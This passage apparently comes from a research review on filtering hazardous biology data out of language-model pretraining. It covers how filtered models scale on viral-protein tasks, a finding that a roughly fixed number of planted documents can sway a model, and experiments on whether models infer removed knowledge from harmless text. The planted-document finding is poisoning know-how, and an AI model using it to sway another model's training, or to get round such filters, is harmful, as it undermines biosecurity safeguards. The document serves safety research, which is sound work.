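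On viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened. For misuse risk, what a filtered model can do matters more than how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

The trend could also reverse, because larger models need fewer examples to learn a fact. Shilov and colleagues cite research which found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow. If missed documents work the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of a growing corpus will eventually let through enough to influence the model. Planted documents are a special case, however, because an attacker writes them to have as much effect as possible. Rathi and Radford saw no reversal up to 1.8 billion parameters, even with an imperfect classifier, but they consider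 one possible in much larger models.

### Piecing knowledge together from harmless documents

Even a search with perfect recall would leave the harmless documents, and a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from them. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

The clearest evidence that models can infer facts that no training document states comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one of its five tasks, the researchers trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. No document named the city, but the model could afterwards identify it as Paris and answer questions about it. In another task, a model trained only on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased.

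These puzzles were much easier than reconstructing a branch of science. Every training example was a clue to the same simple fact, the model already knew about Paris, and a city's location can be worked out from enough distances. In a pretraining corpus, the clues to a missing laboratory method would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages, and the answer might be a detail, such as the right temperature for a procedure, that can't be worked out from anything else in print.

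The filtering experiments provide more practical evidence, and it points both ways. Some of it suggests that harmless data can replace part of what a filter removes:

- **Stories.** In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues deleted every story on a certain topic. The filtered model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model does after 65% of its training, presumably because other stories use much the same language.
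- **Mutations.** Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viruses gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones.
- **Further training.** The largest model trained without viruses or their relatives closed 63% of its gap on the mutation test after practising on non-viral proteins alone. On other viral proteins, less similar to the practice material, it closed only 33%. An unfiltered model given the same practice stayed ahead.

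Other results suggest that models need text on the subject itself. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model got worse mainly on those families. They conclude that it did not readily transfer its skill between families. On Wikipedia, deleting medicine and chemistry as well as biology reduced the model's knowledge of biology hardly more than deleting biology alone. O'Brien and colleagues' model, trained on data filtered with a blocklist, fell to chance on the cloze test despite the general biology left in that data.

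Most of the evidence that models can infer what a filter removed concerns broad skills, such as predicting ordinary prose or judging whether a mutation will damage a protein. The evidence against it mostly concerns particular subjects and facts, so any specific facts that a model still knows after text filtering more likely came from missed documents and stray passages. All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's best, which may be much better at inferring missing information.
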